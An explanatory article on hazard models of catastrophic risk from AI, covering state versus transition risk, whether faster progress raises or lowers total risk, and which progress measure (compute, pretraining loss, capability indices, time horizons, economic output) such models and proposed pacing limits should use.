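# Which Measure of AI Progress Should Drive Models of Catastrophic Risk

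## Hazard models and the progress measures they can use

A hazard model describes mathematically how the chance of an event changes over time. Actuaries use such models to study deaths, and engineers use them to study failing machine parts. In the past decade a small group of economists and philosophers has applied them to catastrophes that humanity might bring upon itself, including a permanent loss of control over artificial intelligence. Technology drives the danger in these models, so modellers need a measure of how far it has advanced. Candidates for AI include the computing power used to train a system, its test scores, and the money it earns. These measures grow at very different rates and sometimes rank the same systems differently. Until recently modellers could leave the choice open, but in late 2026 AI companies began to propose limits on their own progress, which requires specifying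 the measure to be limited.

### Hazard rate, survival and cumulative risk

The basic quantity in these models is the hazard rate, usually written δ, which is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Suppose it is 1% a year for ten years. Adding up the hazard rate over the period gives 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. The chance of survival is e^(−0.1), or about 90.5%, so the chance of catastrophe is about 9.5%. This is slightly less than 10% because the risk in each year only matters if the world has survived the years before it. The exponential appears because every short stretch of time multiplies the chance of having survived so far by a number slightly below one.

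When the hazard rate varies, an integral replaces the simple sum. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, write the probability of surviving to time t as

S(t) = exp(−∫δ dt), with the integral running from now to t.

The cumulative risk, X, is the area under the hazard curve from now into the indefinite future, and the probability that the catastrophe never happens is e^(−X). That probability is above zero only if X is finite. A hazard rate that settles at any constant level above zero therefore makes catastrophe certain eventually. To keep X finite, the rate has to fall towards zero quickly enough. A decline in proportion to 1/t is too slow, but one in proportion to 1/t² is fast enough.

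The cumulative risk X nearly equals the probability of catastrophe when it is small, but exceeds it substantially when it is large. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI laboratory using a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that an unrestrained final sprint to superhuman AI carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. That figure is high, and Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10% for related questions. A 75% chance corresponds to a cumulative risk of about 1.39. Halving the cumulative risk lowers the chance of catastrophe to 50%, while doubling it raises the chance to about 94%. The hazard rate can also exceed 1, because it is not a probability. It reaches 1.20 a month at the end of Gan's scenario, and a full month at that rate would mean a chance of about 70%.

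### Level and speed

So far δ is only a function of time. To connect it to AI, the modeller makes it depend on a progress variable, A, which measures how far AI has advanced. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call theirs "technology" and assume only that it rises without limit. A given level of A may bring both a widespread ability to engineer pathogens and better vaccines against them, and δ reflects the net effect. Gan uses a capability scale that runs from 0, an AI that fully automates software engineering, to 1, an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses the same kind of scale. Gan's baseline also assumes that the danger ends once AI reaches 1, which makes cumulative risk finite by construction, whereas Trammell and Aschenbrenner have to establish the conditions under which it is finite in their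 model.

People were arguing about which quantity belonged in the hazard function before any AI company took an interest. In Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, a society first accepts more risk for growth and later, once rich, spends money to reduce it. According to a *Summary* of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that the model makes consumption the source of the danger, when technology is the more plausible source of the worst risks. Without the link to consumption, he argued, the model gives no strong reason to expect the danger to fall.

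The hazard may depend on the level of A, on the speed at which A rises, or on both. Risk that depends on the level is called state risk, and it lasts as long as people stay at that level. Asteroids pose a state risk, since each year without a defence is another year of exposure. Transition risk comes from advancing and depends on how fast one advances. In their conference slides on the same model, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) give the knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons as an example of state risk and a frontier virology laboratory as an example of transition risk. Gan compares the two to the risks of a mountain expedition, where each day spent high up is dangerous and so is each stretch climbed.

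Trammell and Aschenbrenner put both kinds into one formula. Leaving policy aside, the hazard rate is proportional to

A^α × (dA/dt)^ζ

Here dA/dt is the speed of progress and ζ is the speed exponent, the power to which that speed is raised. With ζ = 0 speed drops out and only state risk remains. The size of ζ largely decides whether faster progress makes the total risk larger or smaller, and with ζ = 0 faster movement along a fixed path never makes it larger. Gan adds the two kinds instead of multiplying them:

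δ = [h(A) + k(A) × dA/dt] × e^(−safety knowledge)

The term h(A) is the state risk of operating a model of capability A, and k(A) is the risk per unit of capability gained, which Gan calls step hazard. The last factor covers one kind of safeguard. Safeguards are everything that lowers the hazard at a given level of AI, including alignment methods, monitoring, defences and policy. In Gan's units, adding about 0.69 to the stock of safety knowledge halves the hazard, but nobody has measured how much research that takes.

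### The candidates

The measures in use that could serve as A fall into three groups: the inputs to AI development, the capabilities of the resulting models, and the models' effects on the world.

The inputs include training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Large models require a vast number of operations. The publication Transformer estimates that a standard laptop would take 30 million years to perform 10^27 FLOP. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Researchers express improvements as a factor, so a method that reaches the same performance with a third of the compute is a threefold gain.

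The first measure of ability is pretraining loss, a base model's average error in predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) of text it has not seen. Also called log-perplexity, it is measured on a logarithmic scale as error per token, and lower is better. A capability index gives each model one score, in points, fitted from its results on many benchmarks. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains the best-known example, which places models and benchmarks on a single scale of difficulty, so that a model can get a score without being tested on every benchmark. A time horizon is the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, measured in the minutes or hours they take a human. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can help cause one specific severe harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a design in which novices try to carry out a simulation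 of the core steps of a biological attack, some with access to the model and some without. The result is the difference between the two groups' success rates.

The remaining measures are of AI's effects. Economic output is the monetary value of what AI produces per year. AI's share of work is the percentage of some body of tasks that AI performs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing this share for AI research and development.

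The groups of measures form a rough causal chain in which compute and methods lead to abilities, and abilities lead to effects, with a delay at each step. Input measures can therefore give early warning of a danger, but they are only indirectly connected to the harm. Output measures are closer to real-world effects, but a model could cause a catastrophe before it earns any revenue.

### Doubling times and logarithmic charts

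Several of these quantities grow exponentially, and the usual measure of their pace is the doubling time, which is how long a quantity takes to double. A quantity with a doubling time of d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) a year. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, so it grows fourfold in a year and eightfold in eighteen months. If it doubled every two years, it would grow by a factor of only about 1.4 a year.

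A linear scale shows repeated doubling badly. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* plots the long-term history of world GDP on one, and the line runs flat along the bottom, then suddenly turns vertical. On a logarithmic scale, each equal step up multiplies the quantity by the same factor, so steady doubling becomes a straight line and a change of pace becomes a visible bend. But sizes near the top look smaller than they are, because the latest doubling takes up the same height as any other even though it adds more than all earlier growth combined.

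Progress in loss or on a capability index is measured in points or fractions of a point per year, rather than in doublings. The zero of a capability index is set by convention, so "twice the score" means nothing, just as 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to figures that OpenAI had released for its own models. In these fits, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The second slope is about seven times the first, but neither converts into a doubling time without further assumptions.

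### Limits tied to a measure

The idea behind those figures is pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI advances. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for it in an essay, and his follow-up lists a speed limit among its principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the follow-up section by section. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist went further in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), proposing common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Developers would not cross these limits until their ability to monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone. Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which released the company's own loss curve and set out three drawbacks of basing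 a limit on loss.

The choice of measure can change which models a limit allows. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly the same pretraining loss but score 127 and 149 on a capability index. A limit on loss would treat them the same, while a limit at 140 index points would allow GPT-4o and forbid o3.

The choice of progress measure also affects hazard models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's loss figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Over much of that period, growth in the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index sped up. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024. If a model's hazard depends only on the level of A, using loss as the measure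 makes the estimated danger from OpenAI's models almost flat over those years, while using the index makes it rise faster and faster. Measures of ability can also differ from one another. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four and found strong evidence of acceleration in three but not the fourth.

### Four tests for a progress variable

One test of a measure is whether it rises when danger rises. None of the candidates accounts for safeguards, so a fair test is whether a higher reading goes with a higher hazard when safeguards are held fixed. A measure can fail by missing a danger. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code, so the loss does not reflect any danger that arises there. A measure can also fail by rising when nothing has become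 more dangerous, as output would if more offices bought the same harmless software.

The measure should also be an interval scale, meaning that equal steps represent equal amounts of capability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no such scale exists for AI capability, because every available measure is of something related to capability but not identical to it, and may exaggerate or understate the real differences. Hazard models depend on this spacing more than modelers tend to say. Gan's model assumes that three quarters of the full-speed risk arises in the upper half of the capability scale, which is a definite claim only if there is a fact about where the halfway point lies.

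Third, the measure must respond to the policies under debate. These include pauses, minimum shares of compute for safety research, a rule that laboratories do their research with older models, and caps on the hazard itself. If a policy changes the danger but not the measure, a model built on that measure will wrongly show that the policy has no effect. The model can just as easily overstate a policy that changes the measure but not the danger. In a comment on Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Zach Stein-Perlman objected that a limit on pretraining loss would not restrict later training, and that algorithms would keep improving. He also thought developers could easily raise their models' loss while barely reducing the abilities they care about. Davidmanheim thought loss was harder to game than most alternatives, but agreed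 that a limit on pretraining alone would not be enough.

The last question is whether outsiders can observe the measure. The hazard rate itself would be ideal to track, and Gan's list of what a regulator must see under each rule includes "the hazard itself, as assessed by third parties". But nobody can measure it directly, so modelers need a stand-in, and some stand-ins are also hard to observe. OpenAI computes its loss on text from its own private codebase, so nobody outside can repeat the measurement. Outsiders who are given access may still be unable to publish what they see. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation group METR examined internal evidence of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help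 other developers move faster. Pachocki had the same worry about OpenAI's loss figures, which give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, but decided to publish them.

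## When faster progress raises or lowers total risk

In the December 2024 draft of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that delaying a dangerous technology often does not reduce the harm it does, even for someone who cares only about humanity's long-term survival. Calls to slow AI down usually assume that delay does reduce harm. Their argument begins with an undisputed step of calculus, but the assumptions around it are disputed, and several look doubtful for AI.

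### Crossing a dangerous stretch faster

Suppose that all risk is state risk. Cumulative risk is an integral over time, but one can also add it up over levels of technology, A. If technology advances at a speed of dA/dt, it needs a time of dA ÷ (dA/dt) to cross a small stretch dA. Putting that in place of dt gives

X = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A) ÷ (dA/dt) dA

The first integral is over time from now on, and the second is over every level of technology from today's upwards. They are equal, but the second has speed in the denominator. Moving faster through a range of levels therefore lowers the risk from that range without changing the risk from other levels. A range that takes four years to cross at a hazard rate of 1% a year adds 0.04 to X. At double speed it adds 0.02, and a sudden jump over the range would add nothing.

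With the acceleration, the world spends less time at each level of technology, and it had to pass through those levels anyway. The acceleration may still look like a mistake to people living through it, because if the hazard rate rises with technology, faster progress brings the more dangerous years sooner and raises the risk over the next decade. Stagnation is the worst choice in this setting because it eventually makes catastrophe certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The hazard rate may have been much lower then, but humanity would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs again, and if such shocks kept recurring, one of those standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

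Their simulation illustrates the size of the effect. It starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and the hazard rate reaches 0.1% a year by the present day, a figure they take from the economist Nicholas Stern. Technology grows by 2% a year, and the chance of surviving from now on is about 65%. If technology leapt ten years ahead overnight, the leap would remove the next ten years from the hazard curve, an area of about 0.011. This would multiply the chance of survival by e^0.011, or about 1.011, raising it by roughly 0.7 percentage points. The gain is small because a hazard of 0.1% a year adds little risk over ten years.

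### Safeguards that keep to the calendar

The result only helps if the path eventually becomes safe. If cumulative risk is infinite, removing a finite part leaves it infinite. The result therefore offers no reassurance to someone who thinks technology has made the world steadily more dangerous and sees no reason for that to change. A permanent acceleration can sometimes make an otherwise infinite cumulative risk finite. If the hazard rate is 1/A, for example, survival is impossible when A grows in proportion to time but possible when A grows like t².

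The other requirement is that everything affecting the hazard must speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show what happens otherwise with a small counterexample:

δ = A × x, with x = 1/(1 + t)²

Here x stands for safeguards that improve over time at a rate that doesn't depend on how fast A grows. Let technology grow as A = (1 + t)^k, where a higher k means faster growth. For any k below 1, the cumulative risk is 1/(1 − k). At k = 0.5 it is 2, which leaves a 13.5% chance of survival. At k = 0.75 it is 4, and the chance of survival is under 2%. When k is 1 or more, the cumulative risk is infinite. Acceleration can therefore turn a survivable future into certain catastrophe, because safeguards on a fixed schedule don't improve fast enough to offset the growing danger.

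Faster progress can raise total risk if it speeds up dangerous capabilities but not the defences against them. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, describes a philanthropist who makes academic science more productive, which brings forward the ability to engineer dangerous viruses. The best defence might have come from AI, which companies develop largely outside universities and on their own schedule. The grants would then give terrorists the weapons before anyone had the defence, and many people would die unnecessarily. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a ministerial lecture, presents the same idea in general form. The chance of extinction depends on the stocks of dangerous capability and defensive capacity, and it rises when the first grows faster than the second.

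A modeller has to decide which AI safeguards change with A and which change with calendar time. A monitoring tool that runs on the newest models improves when they do, but a law that takes three years to pass still takes three years if models improve twice as fast. Most real safeguards probably lie between the two, and whether faster progress is safer can depend on the mix.

### Wealth and the price of safety

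Nothing so far explains why the future should become safe at all. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's explanation is economic: richer societies will pay more for safety. They let A be the most that society could consume and x the share of this that it actually does consume, so consumption is C = A × x. Society gives up the rest for safety, through bans on risky production or spending on things like pandemic detection. The hazard rate becomes

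δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

where δ̄ is a constant. A 1% rise in technology raises the hazard by about α%, and a 1% cut in the share consumed lowers it by about β%. They assume that β is larger than α. This means that a society could always reduce the danger by holding its consumption steady and devoting all further growth to safety. If it could not, only an economy that shrank to nothing would survive.

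An imaginary planner then chooses x to make people as well off as possible over time, discounting the future in the ordinary way. While society is poor, the planner sacrifices nothing, and the hazard rises as technology advances. Once society is wealthy enough, the planner starts making sacrifices, and the hazard begins to fall. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve and have drawn similar curves for pollution. Risk already followed this curve in Aschenbrenner's 2020 paper, where, according to Clancy, inventors choose between conventional technology and safety technology.

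Whether the fall is quick enough depends on γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Doubling someone's consumption divides the value of their next dollar by 2^γ. If γ is 1, every doubling adds the same amount of wellbeing, so wellbeing has no upper limit. If γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and wellbeing approaches a ceiling. People near that ceiling have little to gain from more consumption and much to lose in a catastrophe.

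Survival is possible only if γ is above 1. The planner raises consumption until the benefit of another 1% equals the expected loss from the added hazard. When γ is above 1, that benefit shrinks towards zero as society gets richer, while the value of the future levels off. The hazard rate must therefore also shrink towards zero to keep the two sides equal. It does so exponentially, which keeps cumulative risk finite. At γ = 1 the hazard rate falls only as 1/t, and below 1 it settles at a constant, so in both cases catastrophe eventually comes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use γ = 1.5, a central estimate from macroeconomics.

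With the other values in their simulation (α = 1 and β = 2), the hazard rises by 2% a year before the turning point and in the long run falls by only 0.4% a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve. Potential consumption keeps growing at 2% a year, but actual consumption eventually grows at 0.8%, because society gives up an ever larger share of it. Popular accounts tend to leave out that the world that survives in this model is heavily regulated. Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration*, a newsletter article on the 2024 draft, ends by suggesting that slowing AI may be the biggest risk. The paper warns that its results are no argument against regulating risky technologies, since one of the main ways growth helps is by bringing strict regulation sooner.

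The case for speed is stronger if a good planner sets policy, for two reasons. Faster growth brings forward the years when people are wealthier and more cautious, and the prospect of a better future gives people more reason to protect it now. The evidence that real societies behave this way is weaker. Clancy lists signs that rich countries have been turning towards safety for decades, including a rising share of research devoted to health and a sharp increase since 1970 in the cost of complying with health, safety and environmental rules. This evidence is correlational, and people who spend more to extend their own lives do not necessarily spend more to prevent extinction.

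Governments also seem to be far from the planner's choice. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley estimate that $400 billion of well-chosen spending over ten years would lower the chance of an existential catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, from 1.85%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that this implies a β of at least 87, compared with 2 in their simulation. If that figure is right, giving up 1% of consumption would cut the hazard by more than half. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that about $100 million was spent specifically on existential risk in 2020, though Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider this far too low as a measure of all safety effort. If policy is this far from optimal, their reasons for expecting wealth to bring safety are weaker, and they say that bad enough policy could reverse their conclusion.

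### When the act of advancing is dangerous

All of this assumes state risk, but much of the worry about AI concerns the next system someone builds. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a ball might destroy the civilisation that draws it. Similarly, in the economist Charles Jones's 2016 "Russian roulette" model, each new technology carries some chance of catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's slides give the example of building an AI whose effects are unknown but immediate.

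With policy included, their hazard rate for such dangers is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × (dA/dt)^ζ × x^β

Leave policy out for now by holding x fixed at 1. The same change of variables then gives

X = ∫ δ̄ × A^α × (dA/dt)^(ζ−1) dA

Faster progress means less time spent at each level, which reduces the exponent on speed from ζ to ζ − 1. Acceleration therefore lowers the total risk if ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged if ζ is exactly 1, and raises it if ζ is above 1.

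In the earlier example, the stretch lasts four years at a hazard rate of 1% a year, which adds up to 4%. At half speed it lasts eight years. With ζ = 0 the hazard rate stays at 1%, so the total doubles to about 8%. With ζ = 1 the rate halves to 0.5% and the total is still 4%. With ζ = 2 the rate falls to 0.25% and the total falls to 2%. Doubling the speed instead halves the total with ζ = 0, leaves it unchanged with ζ = 1, and doubles it with ζ = 2.

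| Speed exponent ζ | Half speed (8 years) | Normal speed (4 years) | Double speed (2 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| 1 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 2% | 4% | 8% |

The exponent ζ describes how risk changes when people run several risky experiments at once. If ζ = 1, as in the Russian roulette model, each experiment carries the same risk however many others are under way. If ζ is above 1, running experiments at the same time is more dangerous than running them one after another. That could be true of AI if developers who release models in quick succession have less time to understand each one. Nobody has measured ζ for AI, and whether a pause looks helpful or harmful depends on the assumed value.

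At ζ = 1, slowing down doesn't change the risk of reaching a given level of technology, but stopping early avoids the more advanced experiments. Jones's planner eventually stops if γ is above 1. If every 1% rise in technology carries a 0.01% chance of catastrophe and γ is 2, the formula Trammell and Aschenbrenner derive has the planner stop at 101 times the level at which life is just worth living, whatever the discount rate. They also show that this result depends on ζ being exactly 1. If ζ is even slightly below 1, moving to the next level fast enough carries almost no risk, so the planner would always prefer that to stopping. If ζ is slightly above 1, the same is true of moving slowly enough.

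Stopping is also safe in this formula, because the hazard is zero at zero speed whenever ζ is positive. In reality, nuclear weapons would still pose a risk. The December 2025 revision of the paper therefore combines the two kinds of risk, and its abstract concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high".

Suppose the 1% a year consists of 0.5% state risk and 0.5% transition risk, with ζ = 2. At normal speed, the four-year stretch still adds 4%. At half speed it adds 5%, because the extra years of state risk outweigh the reduction in transition risk. At double speed it also adds 5%, because the extra transition risk outweighs the reduction in state risk. Normal speed is safest in this case, but if the state risk were a hundred times smaller, the safest speed would be a tenth of normal. 2PM's *Strategy*, a business commentary that quotes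 the revised paper, concludes that slower progress is safer only under extremely narrow conditions. The arithmetic doesn't support "extremely narrow", since the only conditions are that ζ is above 1 and that the present speed is above the safest one.

### What a policy response changes

Bringing the planner back moves the threshold. Once society has begun to make sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk as long as

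ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1)

With β = 4 and γ = 2, for example, the threshold rises from 1 to 5. Faster progress makes each year more dangerous, so the planner spends more on safety that year. The dangerous period is also shorter, so total risk can fall even when experiments are riskier when run together. Before the planner begins making sacrifices for safety, spending does not respond in this way and the threshold stays at 1.

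Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that standard estimates of γ, which are 2 or below, put the optimal path on the safe side of this line, provided survival is possible and α is not below −1. But they warn that the formula exaggerates one advantage of speed, because it assumes that each sacrifice protects against all the experiments under way at that moment. This is true of monitoring wastewater for new diseases, since the same monitoring covers any number of laboratories. But if every laboratory must install its own safety equipment, doing the experiments together saves nothing. Much AI safety work is like installing this equipment, because someone has to test each new model separately. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also say that their treatment of transition risk is not a thorough study, and that in other plausible models policy probably would not make acceleration safe.

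### Objections from AI

Some critics think that AI fits none of this, because its danger comes all at once. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats the creation of superintelligent AI as a single event that either goes badly or produces an AI able to remove most other threats to humanity. The risk then depends on how well prepared people are when it happens, and preparation takes years of alignment research. The paper's guess is that a superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. Waiting also means another year of exposure to every other risk. On Ord's estimates, nuclear war carries about a 1-in-1,000 chance of existential catastrophe per century, or 0.001% a year, which is a thousandth of the gain from a year's delay.

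The one-point figure is little more than a guess, but the conclusion does not need it to be accurate. At the 0.1% a year that Trammell and Aschenbrenner use for the present hazard, delay would reduce total risk as long as a year of research lowered the danger by more than 0.1 percentage points. According to the 2022 paper, the strongest case for speed is that an aligned AI could help to control other new technologies, such as synthetic biology. If those technologies add more than about 1% a year to the risk, faster progress becomes the safer choice.

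This is consistent with the calculus, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner already concede that acceleration can be harmful in a world like the one in the counterexample, where safeguards improve with calendar time. A better reply is that alignment research may not advance with calendar time either. According to the same 2022 paper, the research should become more useful as superintelligence gets closer, because researchers can then experiment on the methods that developers will use. A pause that also freezes the models available for study would therefore gain less than a full point a year.

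Others object that the hump may be too high. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a forum discussion, one commenter accepts that speeding through reduces the area under the curve but suspects that the argument fails if the peak is high enough. This is a mistake if the world must cross the hump, because a higher peak makes lingering worse. But a high peak can be a reason not to cross at all. In Gan's model, the final sprint to superhuman AI has a cumulative risk of 1.39, which a world that stood still at 0.1% a year would take almost 1,400 years to accumulate. Catastrophe would still be certain in the end, but anyone who cares mainly about the next few centuries would rather wait. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that concern for the short term can justify slowing technology.

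The argument that richer societies will pay more for safety also has problems. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 discussion of Aschenbrenner's first draft, Carl Shulman pointed out that states pay for dangerous technology because they fear their rivals, and that this fear does not fade as they get richer. Another participant asked why the draft's charts span hundreds of years when people usually discuss AI risk over 20 to 100 years. The question matters more now that some forecasters expect AI to replace the best human researchers within a year or two. At 2% growth, a society gets only about 4% richer in two years, which will hardly change what it is willing to pay for safety.

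Rivalry also undermines the assumption of a single planner. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Giving each firm more resources always brings human-level AI sooner, but it can make that AI more or less dangerous, depending on whether the market is above or below a critical size. Above that size, firms race even though reaching human-level AI has negative expected value for them. In this model, the effect of faster progress on risk therefore depends on how firms change their safeguards at the same time.

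Society can also lower the hazard at a given level of technology without changing the pace of progress, for example by spending more on safety, so speed may be the wrong thing to argue about. According to the Australian Treasury lecture, Jones has calculated in later work that spending 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI's existential risk can be justified even by people who give no weight to future generations, and his baseline figure is above 8%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that supporting vaccines while discouraging research that helps people engineer pathogens may do more good than speeding or slowing everything. They oppose broad slowdowns but support well-targeted safety measures that barely slow general progress. Their conclusion does not settle whether to limit frontier AI, which would be narrower than slowing all technology but broader than banning one dangerous use.

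### What A would be for AI

For pure state risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner barely need to define A, because any quantity works if it keeps rising and determines the hazard rate. Once they add policy, A becomes the most that society could consume, which is an amount of output. This definition suits an argument about wealth better than one about AI, because a laboratory could build a catastrophic system before adding anything to what people can consume.

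They also treat technology as a single sequence of inventions and say that their results apply only to faster movement along that sequence. Developing risky technologies earlier, without the ones that reduce risk, changes the order and may well be harmful. Trammell is now studying how both the speed and the order of technological development affect catastrophic risk, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. The same problem can arise within AI alone, since a model can improve at writing code and planning cyberattacks while the tools for monitoring it stay the same.

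The gap is harder to ignore for transition risk, because the formula includes the speed of progress, which has to be measured in some unit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that one "new technology" can mean either one more unit of A or a fixed percentage increase in it, and that the exponent describing how danger grows with the level of A depends on which meaning is used. They don't specify the quantity or its units for AI. "Half speed" in the four-year example could mean that training compute takes twice as long to double, or that scores on a capability index rise half as fast. A developer with better algorithms could meet the first condition without meeting the second.

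## What changes when progress is put on a different scale

Two modellers can agree on every fact about AI and still measure its progress differently, one in hours of time horizon and the other in points on an index. Often this matters no more than a choice between miles and kilometres, but with some common hazard formulas it determines whether the modelled risk rises or falls.

### Three kinds of scale

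Someone who compares two bowls of water by hand can tell which is hotter but not by how much. This gives an ordinal scale, which records only order. Celsius is an interval scale, on which differences are also meaningful. Warming from 20 to 30 °C is half as large a change as warming from 100 to 120 °C. But Celsius puts zero at the freezing point of water, so ratios of Celsius temperatures are meaningless. Kelvin is a ratio scale because it starts at absolute zero. In kelvins, 60 °C is about 333 and 30 °C is about 303, so the first is about 10% hotter than the second.

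The psychologist S. S. Stevens drew these distinctions in 1946. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains, he classified scales by which conversions lose no information. A ratio scale allows multiplying every number by a positive constant, as in converting inches to centimetres. An interval scale also allows moving the zero, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. An ordinal scale allows any conversion that keeps the order.

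A claim is only worth making if it stays true under the conversions its scale allows. The comparison of the two warmings stays true in Fahrenheit, where the steps become 18 and 36 degrees. The claim that 60 °C is "twice as hot" as 30 °C becomes false in Fahrenheit, because those temperatures are 140 and 86 °F. According to the encyclopedia article *Measurement and Measurement Theory*, science has little use for observations whose truth depends on the choice of scale.

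### No interval scale for capability

Lewis argues against measuring capability on an interval scale because a test score is only loosely connected to the skill it samples, and that skill is only loosely connected to what people care about. These connections are enough to preserve order, since whoever does better on a maths test is probably better at maths, but they don't show how much better. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 and another gets 4, we wouldn't conclude that the first is 50% better at maths. Benchmarks are exams for models, so their percentages have the same weakness.

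IQ test designers rank people by their results and then fit the ranking to a bell curve. The step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 because the designers define it that way. Stevens described this problem in a passage reproduced in Open Measure's *Basic Empirical Operations*, writing that the useful scales of intelligence are ordinal scales meant to approximate interval scales.

Lewis regards the Epoch Capabilities Index as the IQ of AI models. Its spacing comes from an S-shaped curve that converts benchmark scores into units of capability. On a typical curve, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. According to Lewis, Epoch AI's researchers also tried a straight line, cut off at both ends, and it fitted the data about equally well. The data therefore do not determine the spacing. Lewis considers this a minor problem because the broad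 picture barely changes. He worries more that people keep designing benchmarks to separate the newest models, so the scale changes along with the capabilities it measures.

Epoch AI describes its index as linear, meaning that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Epoch also says that other things people care about need not change linearly with the index.

Some measures have a true zero, most clearly time horizons, but a ratio scale for minutes is not a ratio scale for capability. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If every minute represented an equal amount of capability, this one update would be a bigger advance than all the progress in computing up to Opus 4.5. Lewis similarly argues that a model that needs a tenth of the compute to match an older one is not necessarily ten times as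 capable.

Different measures of AI progress can give very different sizes for the same step between models. Many people were less impressed by the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 than by the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. In Epoch AI's early work on its index, the later step was about twice as large as the earlier one. Measured in time horizons, it was about 30 times as large.

Lewis thinks some spacings are better than others. People can often rank large gaps by size, and he accepts that capability is closer to linear in the index than in the index raised to the 250th power. He also sees some hope in the history of temperature. The physicist Ernst Mach observed that different thermometer fluids expand unevenly relative to one another, and argued that no fact determines which expands most evenly until people choose a standard. Physicists still arrived at a scale based on thermodynamics by refining theory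 and instruments together. AI could go the same way, but it has further to go, because thermometer fluids disagree only slightly, whereas one measure of AI rises in a straight line while another keeps doubling.

Lewis concludes that economic measures are perhaps the least bad way to summarize AI as a whole. The price people will pay for a better model shows how much they value the improvement, though not how much more capable the model is. It is also easier to see why a doubling of unemployment would matter than why an index score of 300 would. But economic measures have problems too. Revenue and investment have grown roughly exponentially, yet effects on employment remain hard to find. One reader replied that, on its current trend, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of gross world product in about three years.

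This conclusion is less useful for hazard models, because AI can be very valuable without being dangerous, and vice versa. Lewis's other recommendation, to break a broad question into specific ones and argue about each in its own units, suits these models better. For cyberattacks, the units could be incidents or insurance premiums.

### Relabelling the progress variable

A hazard model can do without a true scale of capability. It needs a quantity that determines the hazard, and a formula for the hazard in that quantity's units. Suppose that one modeller uses A, another uses B, and a fixed rule connects the two:

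B = f(A)

Here f is smooth and always rising. The derivation that follows is this reference's own, though it needs nothing beyond the chain rule of calculus. When A advances at a speed of dA/dt, B advances at

dB/dt = f′(A) × dA/dt

where f′(A) is the number of units of B that one unit of A is worth at that level.

With pure state risk, each value of B matches exactly one value of A, so the second modeller can look up the hazard for any B by finding the matching A. Both models then give the same hazard rate on every date, and therefore the same cumulative risk. The sum over levels of technology also agrees:

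∫ δ ÷ (dA/dt) dA = ∫ δ ÷ (dB/dt) dB

Changing the scale of progress from A to B = f(A) multiplies the width of each small stretch by f′(A) and the speed of crossing it by the same factor. The time taken to cross it therefore stays the same, just as a drive takes equally long whether the road signs are in miles or kilometres.

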